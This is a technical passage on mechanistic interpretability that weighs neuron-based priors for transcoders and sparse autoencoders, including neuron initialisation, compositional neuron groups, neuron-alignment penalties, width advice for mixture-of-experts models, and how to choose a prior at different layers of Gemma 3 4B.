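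Some decoder alignment follows from the choice of encoder, even though the decoders started at zero and training had to find their directions. A latent that reads the same part of the input as a neuron is active when the neuron is active, and the neuron's down column is then part of the output the latent is trained to predict.

The random transcoder is also a counterexample to the claim that a good dictionary must consist of neurons. It had far fewer aligned latents and a slightly lower FVU. A good dictionary can therefore use neurons or other directions. Since two dictionaries with such different directions fit the layer about equally well, the training loss can't determine which one has the right units.

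Initialising latents from neuron directions also makes retraining with another seed a weaker test. If both runs initialise about 13 latents from every neuron direction, nearly every latent in one run has a counterpart in the other before training begins. A match after training is then much weaker evidence that the two runs learned the same unit independently.

A better control would start each encoder at a random mixture of several effective encoders. These mixtures would still lie among the directions that the layer reads, but wouldn't single out any neuron. If dictionaries started this way trained more slowly and had higher KL than those started from single neurons, that would be evidence that the individual neurons matter.

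### Building units from groups of neurons

A dictionary can also use neurons as ingredients without treating each one as a unit. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, do this with semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. They collect the MLP activations for many tokens in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as

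A ≈ Z Y,

where every entry of Y must be zero or positive. Each column of Z is a feature, a weighted group of neurons whose weights can have either sign. Each column of Y gives the strength of every feature on one token. Because features can only be added, never subtracted, the method tends to find parts that combine into the whole. The direction that feature j writes to the residual stream is

fⱼ = Σᵢ Zᵢⱼ downᵢ.

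Any direction in the space of MLP activations, including any decoder direction of an SAE trained there, is a weighted sum of neurons. The neuron prior comes from also requiring the groups of neurons to be small. After fitting, only the largest few per cent of the weights in each column of Z remain. Keeping 1% in Llama 3.1 8B would leave 143 of a layer's 14,336 neurons in each group.

Shafran and colleagues tested 100 to 400 features per layer in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. A language model described each feature, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. Each feature's score was the logarithm of the ratio of its average similarity to the fitting sentences to its average similarity to the neutral ones. More than 75% of features scored above zero. This is a weak test, since a feature with average similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 would pass.

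With 100 features, the method generally matched or exceeded public SAEs trained on the MLP output, and it beat SAEs of the same size trained on the same MLP activations. The same-size comparison controls for data and width, but SAEs are designed to be overcomplete, and 100 latents is a very small dictionary for one. In the comparison with public SAEs, the SAE descriptions came from a different pipeline, and Shafran and colleagues suggest that some of their method's score may come from Y, which links each feature directly to its texts.

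They also amplified each feature while the model continued the phrase "I think that", and had a language model rate the continuations for concept and fluency. They tried seven strengths in both directions, generated eight continuations for each, and kept the best setting for every feature. The neuron groups steered the model better than public SAE latents and difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral texts from the average on texts about the concept.

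The groups have some structure that a list of single neurons wouldn't show. Features for different weekdays share a core set of neurons and differ in a few others that promote or suppress particular days. Applying the factorisation again to the features merges those for JavaScript and Python into a broader programming feature. This supports building features from neurons, but a few hundred features can't cover a whole layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that systematic large-scale comparisons with SAEs are still limited. In general, 400 features can't exactly reproduce activations with thousands of dimensions, although Arora and colleagues list the method among techniques without reconstruction error.

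### Forcing latents towards neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested two stronger constraints on transcoders. Their alignment penalty, the Sparse Neuron Reconstruction Loss, starts from neuron initialisation and adds three operations to each training step:

1. For each latent, find the four neurons whose effective encoders and down columns are most similar to its encoder and decoder.
2. Add up the four effective encoders, weighted by their similarity to the latent's encoder, and do the same for the decoder side.
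3. Reward the latent for having an encoder and decoder close to these sums.

The penalty raised the aligned share to 67% but gave the worst KL of the four transcoders with k = 32. It also pulled latents towards single neurons instead of small groups. When a latent was active, its closest neuron was among the layer's top 128 in 71% of cases, up from 64% without the penalty. But the chance that at least one of its next three closest neurons was in the top 128 fell from 77% to 57%.

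The form of the penalty helps explain this. If the four neurons' directions are perpendicular, any mixture of them gets the same full reward as an exact copy of one. The encoders start as near copies, so they already get almost the full reward, and turning them into mixtures would barely increase it.

The other constraint, the Neuron Feature Transcoder, assigns 16 latents to each neuron and sign, 327,680 in total. A latent can be active only if its parent neuron is among the most active in the layer. At most four latents per parent are then eligible for the final k places. This splits the cases where a neuron is active into narrower groups, such as "red" and "transparent".

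This strict rule raised FVU by only 0.026, which is good evidence that subdividing neurons can account for most of what an ordinary transcoder reconstructs, but not that the subdivisions are easier to understand. For 50 random neurons, a language model tried to tell apart the groups of text that different latents picked out. Its accuracy was 91.8% for the parent-neuron design, 92.7% with the penalty and 93.7% for an ordinary transcoder.

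In a harder version, the judge had to recognise a group from text that activated its four closest other neurons. Guessing would score 50%. The parent-neuron design scored 59.8% and the penalty 65.7%, both below the ordinary transcoder's 73.1%. Simple k-means clustering of the MLP activations did best, at 76.4%. So neurons that are active together help identify what a polysemantic neuron is responding to, but these constraints made the groups no easier to recognise.

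Restrictions on a dictionary can also fail for reasons unrelated to neurons. Cunningham and colleagues had required each SAE latent to read from and write to the same direction. When they dropped this rule, more latents stayed alive on MLP activations.

### The advice on width and mixture-of-experts models

Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with an expansion factor below four, which they say in practice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models. That conclusion follows only if the expansion factor is the number of latents per neuron. For many dictionaries, it is instead the number of latents per residual-stream dimension. The narrower Llama Scope transcoder for Llama 3.1 8B is "8×" by that measure but has only 2.3 latents per neuron.

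The case against narrow dictionaries is that they may use their capacity on imperfect copies of neurons. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, narrower transcoders matched fewer neurons. The gated MLPs they trained to imitate layer 17 lost even more. These matched 6.3% of the neurons at a quarter of the original width and 0.9% at an eighth, mostly neurons with strong average activations. Yet the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rose only from 0.023 at full width to 0.152 at an eighth. The narrow networks approximated most neurons with mixtures of other units, so the low error didn't show that the original neurons had been lost.

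None of this shows that four is a threshold. The share of matched neurons rises gradually, and a transcoder meant to find new units needn't match every neuron. In sparse probing on Llama 3.1 8B, the narrower Llama Scope transcoder did slightly better than one four times as wide. The advice is reasonable as a warning against replacing thousands of exact units with a similar number of approximate ones, but the number four is a rule of thumb.

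Each layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, has 131,584 neurons, so a typical transcoder with 262,144 latents has only about one latent for each sign of each neuron. Four latents per neuron would require 526,336 latents and about 2.2 billion weights per layer. Across all 40 layers, that is 86 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model has.

Shabalin and Piotrowski expected a perfectly trained transcoder of the usual size to copy the neurons. At layer 26, only 15.8% of its latents were neuron-aligned at a threshold of 0.7, and they covered 25.6% of the neurons. Neuron initialisation raised these shares to 30.7% and 44.0%. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the low alignment as a failure to learn the existing units. It could also mean that the other latents represent useful combinations, but the two readings are hard to separate without explanation scores or causal tests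 for this transcoder.

Their attribution graphs for Gemma 4 26B-A4B also complicate the advice. In most layers, the routed experts carried at most about half of the influence, and the rest went through the shared expert, which processes every token. When they manually inspected two Qwen models, they found that the shared expert's neurons were largely polysemantic. Gemma 4's shared expert has only 2,112 neurons per layer, so a transcoder for it alone would need 8,448 latents to meet the fourfold rule. The evidence supports trying routed neurons before training a huge dictionary for the whole layer, but it doesn't rule out a small dictionary for the shared expert.

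### Choosing the prior at three sites

An analyst who wants to know how Gemma 3 4B represents a colour word could study the residual stream, layer 22, or one of the first few layers.

At layer 22, the neuron prior should be strong, because neuron-aligned latents produce most of the activations in public transcoders there. The analyst can trace a circuit with about 64 sign-split neurons per token and read their activating texts. If the important neurons respond to other things as well as colours, the next step is a transcoder with at least 40,960 latents, preferably trained once from neuron directions and once from random directions. A "red" latent that appears in both versions is more credible than one that appears only in the version trained from neuron directions, and the analyst can still test it by removing its contribution.

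In the first few layers, the same prior could hide the units the analyst is looking for. Neuron-aligned latents are rare there in this model, and transcoder latents isolated bigrams far better than single neurons did. A freely trained transcoder is therefore the better default, with neurons as a baseline. Neuron initialisation is risky as a diagnostic because encoders may stay near neurons even if the layer's useful units are combinations of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiments with dense models used layer 22, so the effect of neuron initialisation on early layers is unknown. The pattern across layers also varies between models. In Qwen 3 1.7B, early layers had the larger aligned share, so an analyst working on that model should measure alignment before choosing an approach.

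The residual stream has no neurons, and its privileged coordinates needn't be meaningful. An analyst could still build a prior from the down-projection columns of earlier MLPs. Just before layer 22, this would give about 225,000 directions from 22 layers, but omit what the embeddings and attention contribute. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer and may help with cross-layer superposition, in which a feature is spread over several layers. A prior based on one layer's neurons would work against that second purpose.

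Here it is reasonable to fit ICA first, with at most 2,560 components, and check whether a few of them separate colour words from similar text and change the model's output when edited. If they do, the analyst may not need a dictionary. If "red" remains mixed with other concepts, it is worth training an SAE freely, without using the neuron basis in its initialisation or loss.
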